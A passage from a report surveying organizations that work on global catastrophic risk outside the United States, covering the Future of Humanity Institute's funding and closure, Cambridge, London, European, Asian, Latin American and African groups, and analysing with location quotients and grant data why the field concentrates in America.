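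Whether to count the association as a government body is therefore a matter of judgment. Leaving it out would make China appear to have no national body for AI safety, but the association has no staff of its own, so counting it as equal to the British institute would greatly exaggerate its capacity.

India announced its institute in January 2025. Singer and colleagues group it with the Canadian and French ones, which also bring existing institutions together instead of starting a new agency. India hosted a large AI summit in February 2026, where the network's members planned to meet. But the membership list published after the Seoul meeting has the same ten names as in 2024 and doesn't include India or China.

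### How governments compare with think tanks

Government bodies are spread over many more countries than the think tanks on published lists. The 50 think tanks and independent institutes in GCRI's 2013 directory had their headquarters in at most six countries. The network's members, together with China's association and India's institute, number only 12 but come from 11 countries and the European Union. This is partly because governments tend to create one institute each, while a city like Washington can have dozens of think tanks. Poor coverage of foreign think tanks is probably another reason.

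General disaster agencies cover even more countries. According to Boyd and Wilson, the Sendai Framework, a 2015 United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, covers 187 countries. That is nearly every country in the world, and far more than any directory of GCR organizations includes.

Government coverage is much less broad for the most extreme risks. Boyd and Wilson quote a recent United Nations assessment, which found that current approaches to disaster risk fail to account for events expected once in 100 or even 1,000 years. Countries with a health ministry and a disaster agency may have nobody assigned to study what would happen if harvests failed worldwide. In New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson were working outside government when they studied how a distant nuclear war would affect the country's food and fuel.

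## Organizations founded outside the United States

Academics, donors and former civil servants have founded groups in Europe, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and Africa to study global catastrophic risk. The best documented are in Britain and Brussels. Most of the known early donors were European, though American money later paid for the largest expansion of the best-known group, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Oxford closed FHI in 2024, with much of its biggest American grant unspent.

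### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher already working at Oxford, founded FHI in 2005. His first donor was James Martin, a British technology entrepreneur. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of the gift paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

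Bostrom began the Future of Humanity Institute with three researchers. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, but he gives a fairly detailed record of the institute's finances.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
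| Oxford Martin School, future technology program | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, first major grant | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy, second major grant | 2018 | £13.3 million |

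The Martin School, Amlin and private individuals gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) about £4.2 million in total over more than a decade. Open Philanthropy then gave it £14.9 million in two grants, more than three times as much. FHI was founded in Britain and got most of its early funding there, and it came to depend on an American donor only in its second decade.

The early shortage of money affected what FHI studied. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes researched less relevant topics to pay the bills. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared weakness by all relying on the same few catastrophe models. FHI developed a way to score that risk, then handed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural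 fit for FHI.

Artificial intelligence became one of FHI's main subjects partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when few universities took the subject seriously. It later added teams on AI governance and biological risks. In March 2020, FHI researcher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk.

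FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, plus interns and visitors. It also started or helped start other organizations. Its AI governance team, by then its largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Why Oxford closed it

Lack of money was not the problem. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the two had been in conflict for years.

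According to Ough, FHI had grown larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and hold conferences without going through university procedures. His staff invented a joke unit of administrative work, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

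Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty's philosophers cared about widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. FHI's donors attached fewer conditions to their money, so it had less reason to produce the kind of work the faculty respected.

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. The freeze prevented FHI from spending much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, which had been the largest donation in the faculty's history. Bureaucracy also kept FHI researchers from expanding a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day during the first wave of COVID-19. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, had an offer of philanthropic money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside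 software engineers.

Internal problems added to the pressure on FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized him for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

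In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he made a racist statement about intelligence, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. He apologized and repudiated the statement. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, which concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

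Oxford has never given a detailed public explanation for closing the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In its statement to Ough, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom reported that the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. In the closing statement on its website, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

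The email cannot have started the conflict, since the freeze came more than two years earlier. But it lost FHI goodwill and took up several months of its director's time when the institute was already in trouble.

The account of a hostile bureaucracy comes mainly from former FHI staff, and the faculty's side is largely missing. Chris Timpson, who became faculty chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. But some of the sharpest criticism of FHI comes from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg concedes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to keep a stable relationship with the faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, a younger and more conventional research group in the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024, so the faculty's rules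 alone probably do not explain FHI's closure.

Senior staff discussed several ways to save FHI, including appointing a separate chief executive, moving to the Faculty of Physics or one of Oxford's colleges, and becoming fully independent, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. The AI governance team gave up the name and continued operating after the institute closed.

The closure removed one organization from Britain's total but did not end the work. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center in Stockholm. Lists have been slow to reflect the closure. Sundaram and Mani still include FHI among their four university institutes mainly dedicated to the subject, although they describe it elsewhere as "now-shuttered". Of the four, only the Cambridge centre is both open and clearly dedicated to the subject.

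### The Cambridge centre

Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped establish the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and became its first executive director while he was still the administrator at FHI. The centre's founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who later supported ALLFED. Tallinn's donation paid for the centre's launch, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*.

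In early 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed 18 full-time staff on its website. Ten were researchers or research assistants, and the other eight were directors, managers and administrators. The list slightly overstates the centre's size, because at least two of the administrators also worked for the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which houses the centre and two Cambridge centres that focus on AI.

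The centre fits in better than FHI did among philosophers, because its neighbors study related subjects and also draw on several disciplines. That may make it more secure, though it still depends on outside donors and research grants.

S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. In 2026 the centre released a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons, which Amadae developed with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. She argues in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* that a generation of arms control experts has died and that others now have to make that generation's knowledge accessible. The project also brings the centre closer to nuclear risk, which is poorly represented in the field's literature.

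The centre was still recruiting in 2026. Bobokova, in *CSER Opportunity*, advertised a full-time research post with funding until July 2029.

### Two London organizations

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank first called Alpenglow. Mercer had been head of external affairs at the development ministry, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer*. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Sophie Dannreuther*.

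Their think tank advises governments on AI, biosecurity and managing extreme risks in general. Its best-known early publication is *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for such risks. Eleven people wrote it, several from FHI and the Cambridge centre. Sandberg notes that a British minister mentioned it favorably in a speech.

By June 2022 the think tank had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money. Tallinn was thus an important early donor to both the Cambridge centre and the London think tank. An unnamed private foundation had given the think tank over £1 million, and two smaller donors had given $100,000 each. These figures come from *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism.

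The Center on Long-Term Risk is a London charity that tries to prevent futures containing suffering on an enormous scale, and it now concentrates on AI. It began in continental Europe as the Foundational Research Institute and later moved from Berlin to London. Its financial records are better than most because British charities have to file accounts. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* lists income of £2.31 million, nearly all from donations, and spending of £2.36 million in 2024.

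The group's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left in August, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its researchers study how language models develop undesirable personas and how to prevent catastrophic conflicts between AI systems.

### Continental Europe

László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born investor who made his fortune in Sweden, founded the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm in 2012 and financed it himself. It focuses mainly on how countries could govern global risks together. It publishes yearly risk reports, and in 2016 it announced a $5 million prize for proposals to improve international decision-making.

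The foundation has relied heavily on British researchers. Cotton-Barratt and others connected with Oxford wrote its 2016 report. Rhodes and Kemp, who mapped the treaties for each hazard, were at Cambridge. These reports would be listed under Sweden if sorted by funder and under Britain if sorted by author, but not under the United States.

Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva in 2021 to work with the United Nations and other international bodies. They worked closely with Cambridge, and the institute and the Cambridge centre ran a network to connect academics with policymakers. The UN disaster risk office published a 2023 briefing note they wrote with Mani, Sundaram and others on hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The institute's early donors and current staff numbers are harder to establish.

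Among these continental groups with available staff figures, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels is the largest. Steven Schuurman, a Dutch technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, conceived it in 2021. It was called the International Center for Future Generations until late 2024. Its *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023) describes it as a Dutch foundation that opened an office in Rotterdam in 2022 and its headquarters in Brussels in September 2023. It would therefore count as Belgian in a list by headquarters but Dutch in a list by registration.

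The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a detailed account of its finances:

| Item | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Full-time equivalent staff | 35 |
| Spending | €7.28 million |
| Income | €5.58 million |
| Drawn from reserves | €1.70 million |
| Spending on staff and contractors | €3.9 million |

The centre paid for nearly a quarter of its 2025 spending from reserves built up from earlier donations. It says it planned this, but it cannot draw on reserves indefinitely, and it now aims to stay the same size and find more donors. Two foundations provided its first funding. It does not accept core funding from governments or companies, although a British government research agency pays for one project, on how to govern attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

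The centre has four programs, on advanced AI, biotechnology, climate interventions and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity). In January 2025 it published a plan for a "CERN for AI", a shared European research institution for trustworthy AI, modeled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its biotechnology team pressed the European Union to include protection against engineered pandemics in new legislation. Other work, such as a survey of 271 neurotechnology companies, has little to do with GCR. The survey found the market shifting from medical devices to consumer products.

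An early description of the centre mentioned existential risks explicitly. It now gives its mission as helping policymakers "anticipate and govern rapid technological change".

The German centre on Sundaram and Mani's list, the Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies, is at Heidelberg University, not the University of Hamburg as they state. It belongs to a group of humanities centres named after the literary scholar Käte Hamburger, which probably explains the mistake. The literary scholar Robert Folger and the archaeologist Thomas Meier became its first directors in 2021, with funding from the German research ministry. The centre brings in visiting fellows to study how different societies have imagined and lived through the end of their worlds. This work is relevant to how people respond to catastrophe, but the centre aims more to understand ideas about the apocalypse than to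 prevent one.

Sundaram and Mani list two French groups, Institut Momentum and the Observatoire des vécus du collapse, that study the possible collapse of industrial society. French writers on collapse usually start from resource limits and ecological damage, and use the term *effondrement* (collapse) rather than "existential risk". Institut Momentum dates from 2011, about the same time as GCRI and the Cambridge centre.

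Several smaller European groups grew out of effective altruism or developed close ties to it. Senter for Langsiktig Politikk is a politically independent think tank in Norway. In France, students at the elite *écoles normales supérieures* founded EffiSciences to encourage research on major global problems. Both groups do at least some of their work in their own country's language. The compiler of an early database of organizations in this field did not include them at first, even though he knew the effective altruism movement well.

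### Asia and the Pacific

Concordia AI in Beijing is the clearest case of a Chinese organization that works on catastrophic risks from AI outside government and universities. Brian Tse, a former policy affiliate of FHI's AI governance group, founded it. It publishes in Chinese and English, and its regular reports are a major source for readers abroad on AI safety research in China. As a social enterprise it can earn money from advice and other services, but it is difficult to tell how much of its income comes from donors or which countries the income comes from.

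Much less is known about the Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity at Peking University. Sundaram and Mani give its name and university but no founder, date, budget or publications. Its name resembles FHI's, but a philosophy center could study the future of humanity without working on catastrophes.

Kyoto University's Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability is also a doubtful entry, in this case because it mainly trains students, though some may later work on catastrophic risks. It opened in 2013 as a five-year doctoral school, supported by a Japanese government program to train future leaders. Its students combine several disciplines to work on problems such as disasters, energy, poverty and disease. "Human survivability" translates a Japanese term for this combined field, which developed separately from Bostrom's idea of existential risk.

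The best-known work in New Zealand comes from a very small group that includes Matt Boyd, who runs a private research company, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago. They have criticized the country's risk register and studied which islands could best preserve a population through an extreme pandemic or a nuclear winter. New Zealand and Australia both did well in these comparisons. In 2023 Boyd, Wilson and colleagues published a longer study of how New Zealand could keep its food, fuel and communications going after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. The charity Islands for the Future of Humanity supported this work.

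New Zealand is remote and has little influence over whether a nuclear war happens. These researchers therefore spend less time than most American and British groups on how to prevent one, and more on how a distant country could survive it and help others recover.

### Latin America and Africa

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Global Catastrophic Risks") aims to improve how governments in Spanish-speaking countries manage these risks. Its founders saw that interest in the subject was growing in English-speaking regions while it remained neglected elsewhere, an imbalance that also appears in lists of organizations and that they wanted to correct. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher, helped start the group, and in 2023 he introduced a new team with members in Spain and Latin America. The group works mainly in Spanish.

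For one of its first large projects, the group worked with ALLFED to write a plan for Argentina to feed itself if a nuclear war or a very large eruption blocked much of the sunlight. Argentina was a sensible choice because it exports far more food than it needs, so its decisions after such a disaster would affect many other countries. The group has also worked on biosecurity and AI policy, and has since added "Observatorio" to its name.

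The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains and supports African researchers who work on AI safety and governance. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, founded it in 2022. It works in English and covers a single hazard. Sundaram and Mani's appendix does not list it under AI, although Abungu was an affiliate of their centre in early 2025.

The African Centre for Disaster Studies appears in the appendix. Dewald van Niekerk founded it in 2002 at what is now North-West University in Potchefstroom, South Africa, three years before Bostrom founded FHI. Its researchers study how communities and local governments deal with hazards such as drought, floods and fires, and it publishes *Jàmbá*, an English-language journal of disaster research. Few of these hazards could cause a global catastrophe by themselves, but knowing how to deal with them would matter a great deal in one, because somebody would have to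 distribute food and water locally after global trade had broken down.

### Who paid, and who knew whom

The table lists the main cases. "Early money" means the largest known funding source in an organization's first years, and a dash marks a detail that could not be established.

| Organization | Host country | Began | Early money | Staff | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Britain | 2005 | British donor | About 40 at peak | English |
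| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Britain | 2011 or 2012 | Estonian donor | 18 in early 2025 | English |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Britain | By 2021 | Estonian donor, through an American fund | – | English |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Sweden | 2012 | Swedish donor | – | English |
| Simon Institute | Switzerland | 2021 | – | – | English |
| Centre for Future Generations | Belgium | 2021 | Two foundations | 35 in 2025 | English |
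| Heidelberg centre | Germany | 2021 | German government | – | German, English |
| Concordia AI | China | – | – | – | Chinese, English |
| Peking University centre | China | – | – | – | – |
| Kyoto University school | Japan | 2013 | Japanese government | – | Japanese, English |
| Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | – | By 2023 | – | – | Spanish |
| ILINA Program | Kenya | 2022 | – | – | English |
| African Centre for Disaster Studies | South Africa | 2002 | – | – | English |

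None of the identified early donors is American, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund operates from the United States. This is limited evidence against the idea that American philanthropy created the field abroad, because the early donors of about half the organizations are unknown, and the smaller groups outside Europe are the most likely to have needed foreign grants. American money clearly mattered later, as it did at FHI.

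More of these organizations have personal connections to Oxford or Cambridge than have American funding. The Cambridge centre's list of affiliates in early 2025 included founders of three other organizations: Abungu of the ILINA Program, Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Sevilla of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Seth Baum of GCRI was on the centre's advisory board, and Tse had been an affiliate at Oxford. Some of these people may have become affiliates after founding their groups, so the list does not prove that Cambridge inspired the groups. But it does show how a researcher in Britain could learn of an organization in Nairobi.

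These connections probably make Concordia AI and the ILINA Program easier for list compilers to find than a Chinese or Kenyan group whose founder has never worked with either university.

The groups without these connections mostly grew out of local research traditions. The South African centre came from disaster studies, the Kyoto school from a Japanese attempt to combine disciplines, the Heidelberg centre from the humanities, and Institut Momentum from French environmental thought. India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, which GCRI listed in 2013, came from national security research. None of the five began by adopting the term "global catastrophic risk".

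A list limited to organizations that use the term would therefore keep the Cambridge centre and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales but drop the South African centre and probably the Kyoto school. A list that accepted any serious work on large disasters would add hundreds of similar university groups, many of them in Asia.

### Regions and hazards without a case

None of the organizations in the table has its headquarters in Brazil, India, Russia or the Arab world, though single-hazard organizations exist in some of these places. The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, works on biosecurity and nuclear policy, and the Middle East Scientific Institute for Security in Amman works on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Finding others would require searching in Portuguese, Arabic, Russian and several Indian languages, and among disaster and security researchers who do not use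 the field's vocabulary.

Southeast Asia and Francophone Africa are also missing, although both are exposed to hazards that concern the whole world. Indonesia had the largest eruption of the past few centuries, at Tambora in 1815. It has many volcanologists, but they would probably not describe their work as research on global catastrophic risk.

AI is the most common subject among these organizations. It was important at FHI and is now a priority for the two London groups, the Brussels centre, Concordia AI and the ILINA Program. FHI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Brussels centre and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales have all worked on engineered or natural pandemics. Nuclear war gets less attention, most of it from researchers in Cambridge and New Zealand.

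No organization in the table works mainly on asteroids or volcanic eruptions, though Mani studies volcanic risk at Cambridge. Space agencies and geological surveys do most of that work, so private groups may see less need for it. It is more surprising that no organization in the table works mainly on ecological collapse. The French groups and the Stockholm Resilience Centre come closest. Since 2007, the centre has studied the limits within which the Earth's natural systems remain stable. It has far more researchers than most GCR organizations, but it usually describes this work as sustainability research.

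## Why so many of the organizations are American

The early organizations dedicated to global catastrophic risk, in Britain and Sweden as well as the United States, started with small sums from a few patrons. Their later growth depended much more on American money, and much of that growth took place where there were already recruits, offices and AI companies, especially around San Francisco Bay.

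The United States also has more think tanks than any other country and many security institutions from the Cold War, and most of the field works in English. Each of these accounts for part of the American lead. But the lead is about as large for some hazards where neither the Cold War nor the AI companies can have mattered much.

### The base rate for think tanks

The usual source for the number of think tanks in each country is the *2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report*, the last in a yearly series from the University of Pennsylvania's Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program. The program counted 11,175 think tanks worldwide, of which 2,203 (19.7%) were American.

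A location quotient compares this base rate with a country's share of a narrower activity:

**location quotient = share of GCR think tanks ÷ share of all think tanks**

A value of 1 means a country has as many GCR think tanks as we would expect from the size of its think-tank sector. The table uses the 50 think tanks and independent institutes in the 2013 directory by Barrett and colleagues.

| Host country | In the 2013 directory | Share | All think tanks, 2020 | Share | Location quotient |
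|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 80% | 2,203 | 19.7% | 4.1 |
| Britain | 3 | 6% | 515 | 4.6% | 1.3 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 6% | 93 | 0.8% | 7.2 |
| China | 0 | 0% | 1,413 | 12.6% | 0 |
| India | 0 | 0% | 612 | 5.5% | 0 |
| All others, or unassigned | 4 | 8% | 6,339 | 56.7% | 0.1 |

A stricter count gives a similar result. Barrett and colleagues used the words "think tank" in their annotations for 18 organizations, 16 of them American, which gives a quotient of 4.5. The Swiss figure is higher but depends on only three entries.

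The American quotient of 4.1 means that the size of the think-tank sector cannot explain the lead by itself. If GCR think tanks were distributed like all the others, about ten of the 50 would be American instead of 40. The quotient does not show why there are 30 more, but some of the excess comes from gaps in the directory. With the coverage rates assumed earlier, 80% in the United States and 30% abroad, the true American share would be 60% and the quotient about 3. The quotient would fall to 1 only if Barrett and colleagues were 16 times as likely to list an American think tank as a foreign one, which seems unlikely.

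The base rate also has problems. It dates from seven years after the directory, and the index's count of Chinese think tanks had nearly tripled in a few years, from 512 in an earlier edition. Some of that increase probably came from better searching, since TTCSP had 70 summer interns updating its database in 2020. The index also listed Finland's 41 think tanks twice, under both Eastern and Western Europe. With the older Chinese figure, the American quotient would be 3.7 instead of 4.1, so errors of this size do not change the conclusion.

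A more serious objection is that most think tanks have nothing to do with catastrophes. Many study schools, taxes or local health services, while the directory is full of institutes for security and foreign policy. TTCSP did not publish a count by country for those subjects, but it did rank the think tanks that work on them. Six of its top 20 for foreign policy and international affairs were in Washington, according to The Washington Diplomat's *DC-based organizations dominate 2020 list of world's top think tanks*. All six are in the 2013 directory. Using 30% as the base rate would lower the American quotient to 2.7.

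### Outside experts and the Cold War

James McGann, who directed the index, told The Washington Diplomat that reliance on outside experts is "deeply embedded in our political culture and institutions". When a new president takes office, people move from think tanks into government. In 2021 Joe Biden chose the president of the Carnegie Endowment to run the CIA, and his new treasury secretary came from Brookings. According to McGann, European governments put more trust in advice from civil servants. A European who wants to influence pandemic policy may therefore join a ministry, while an American with the same aim has good reason to spend a few years at a think tank.

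This probably explains many of the general organizations in the directory. But if government demand for advice were the main cause, the American share should be highest among policy groups. In AI safety, it is higher among technical research groups than among those for policy, governance and advocacy, according to McAleese's 2025 list.

The Cold War left the United States with many institutions that study nuclear weapons and national security. The atomic scientists' groups started in 1945, the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952, the Foreign Policy Research Institute in 1955 and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 1962. The 2013 directory lists all of them. But some of the best-known security think tanks are older than the Cold War, such as the Carnegie Endowment, founded in 1910, and the Council on Foreign Relations, founded in 1921.

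France and Russia also built nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and neither has a think tank in the directory. Their absence is weak evidence, because France would have only about one entry out of 50, and Russia less than one, if entries matched each country's share of the world's think tanks.

Nanotechnology is a better test, because worries about it have little to do with the Cold War. Eight of the ten nanotechnology entries in the directory are American, the same proportion as for think tanks in general. Several of the American biosecurity organizations were also founded after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. The Cold War explains why there were already so many nuclear organizations to list, but the United States also leads on hazards that people began to worry about decades later.

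Current philanthropy cannot explain the number of nuclear organizations. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, interviewed more than 25 people at two meetings in the San Francisco area. He wrote in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that nuclear security received perhaps only about $30 million from philanthropy in total. One grantmaker spent more than five times as much on AI safety that year.

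### How much money there is

Before the field became well funded, GiveWell (2014), the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, estimated that the organizations working on GCR in general had combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, each spent about $1.1 million. The Skoll Global Threats Fund made about $10 million in grants in 2011, but mainly for work on climate change.

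Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its recent totals come from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The table compares them with those of two smaller funders, in millions of dollars. A dash marks a figure that could not be established.

| Funder and subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
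|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 by late summer |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all subjects | – | 34 | 20–40 expected |
| Founders Pledge, GCR program | – | 11 | – |

The AI row covers technical research, security and efforts to bring more people into the field. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

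Founders Pledge, a charity that began in London and advises entrepreneurs on giving, raised its $10.8 million from members and partners. Some of its grants paid for unofficial talks between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability.

These totals are not directly comparable with the 2014 estimate, which mostly left out organizations that work on a single hazard. General work has grown much less than work on AI. The Centre for Future Generations probably spent more in 2025 than all the general groups together in 2014, though not all of its work is on GCR. ALLFED got $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, down from more than $1.1 million in 2021.

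### Which countries receive it

Open Philanthropy's public grants database lists each grant's recipient, subject, amount and date, but not the recipient's country. Readers have to know already that ERA, which received $2.3 million for AI fellowships, is in Cambridge, England, while MIT, which received $3.6 million for research on AI trends, is in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The largest recent grants are no easier to assign to a country. Redwood Research, which will receive more than $70 million over two years, is in Berkeley, California. Epoch AI, which will get $68 million over three years, is an American nonprofit with staff in several countries. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, but Coefficient Giving does not say where Resolution is based.

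The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes enough detail for a count. The table in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names every recipient and the charity that receives the money on its behalf. Assigning each recipient to its generally known headquarters gives these approximate totals:

- **United States:** $23.3 million (68%)
- **Britain:** $3.0 million (9%)
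- **Other European countries:** $3.4 million (10%)
- **Everywhere else:** $0.9 million (3%)
- **No clear headquarters:** $3.8 million (11%)

The American share would be 79% if all the unclear cases were American. Sorting the same grants by the charity that receives the money raises the share to about 90%, because many foreign groups use an American charity as an intermediary. The ILINA Program in Nairobi and the Oxford China Policy Lab receive their grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the London-based Centre for Long-Term Resilience receives its grant through the American branch of Founders Pledge. Of the $7.2 million for organizations clearly based abroad, about $4.1 million goes through American charities, so a map of the field based on payment records would count more than half of the foreign money as American.

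Jaan Tallinn, who funded these grants, is Estonian, but at least two-thirds of them went to American organizations. American donors paid for most of FHI's expansion in Oxford. Where grants go therefore seems to depend less on the donor's nationality than on where the strongest applicants are, or at least the applicants that evaluators know best.

Twelve evaluators recommended the grants in 2025, and nine of them agreed to be named. Two of the nine, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI, and another, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set up the Cambridge centre. Evaluators with these backgrounds have probably heard of most applicants in Berkeley and far fewer of those in São Paulo or Jakarta. There is no sign that the two from MIRI favored their own institute, since their group recommended only $46,000 of the $1.6 million that MIRI received.

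Coefficient Giving's recent efforts to work faster may have a similar effect. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. The recipient, Jacob Tsimerman, has won the Fields Medal, so his reputation was easy to check. A good but unknown group that works in Portuguese would probably take longer to assess.

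### AI companies in California

The American lead was already clear in the 2013 directory, two years before OpenAI existed, so the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic cannot explain how it began. They also cannot explain the American lead among biosecurity think tanks.

Together, the companies have given outside researchers relatively little money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists including Tallinn, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Coefficient Giving committed about 17 times as much to AI safety in 2024 alone.

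The companies matter more as employers. Researchers who want to study the most capable models, or move between a company and a nonprofit, have good reason to live nearby. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at these companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find founders. It is also preparing for a possible surge in donations, some of it presumably from people who became rich through AI. The program and the donations would probably add organizations around San Francisco, and some in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

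China is the main counterexample. It has large AI companies and, by Concordia AI's count, at least 28 AI safety research groups, but few independent nonprofits in the field. Companies may supply subjects to study and people to hire, but independent organizations also need donors and a legal system that lets them operate freely.

### English and effective altruism

Language helps explain why the field's organizations are concentrated in English-speaking countries, but not why so many are in the United States. Canada and Australia are also English-speaking and have good universities, yet together they have only three of the 130 entries in the 2013 directory. India, where much policy research is published in English, has more think tanks than Britain but only one entry.

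Language may have had more influence on recruitment. Effective altruism has sent many people into GCR work, and most of its early writing was in English. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, the latest survey of the movement, found that respondents in several English-speaking countries tended to be older and to have been in it longer. Elsey and Moss suggest this is because people in those countries came across the ideas earlier.

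The survey also gives a rough idea of where potential recruits live. The table's second column gives each region's share of highly engaged respondents, calculated from its share of all respondents and the proportion in that region who described themselves as highly engaged. The third gives each region's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants in 2025.

| Region | All respondents | Highly engaged respondents | Grants |
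|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 30% | 68% |
| Britain | 14% | 20% | 9% |
| Rest of Europe | 32% | 32% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| No clear location | – | – | 11% |

The grants are far more concentrated in the United States than the respondents are. Europe outside Britain has about as many respondents as the United States, but its organizations received about a seventh as much from the fund. If organizations formed where recruits lived, Germany and the Netherlands, which have 13% of respondents between them, would have many more organizations.

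People choose whether to answer the survey, and local organizers can raise their city's numbers by encouraging members to respond. Many respondents also care mainly about global poverty or animals rather than catastrophic risk. Still, a sampling error would have to be very large to account for a gap of this size.

Recruitment through effective altruism explains Britain's position better. Britain has less than 5% of the world's think tanks but 14% of the respondents, and London has more respondents than any other city. In Oxford, 72% of respondents described themselves as highly engaged, the highest share for any major center. The movement took shape in Oxford several years after FHI opened, so it was not the reason FHI began, but FHI and its successors could hire from it.

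Elsey and Moss found that 34% of respondents in Britain had moved there from another country, compared with 12% of those in the United States. Because the American group is larger, the number of migrants is similar in the two countries, each accounting for between 4% and 5% of everyone in the survey.

### How one grant leads to others nearby

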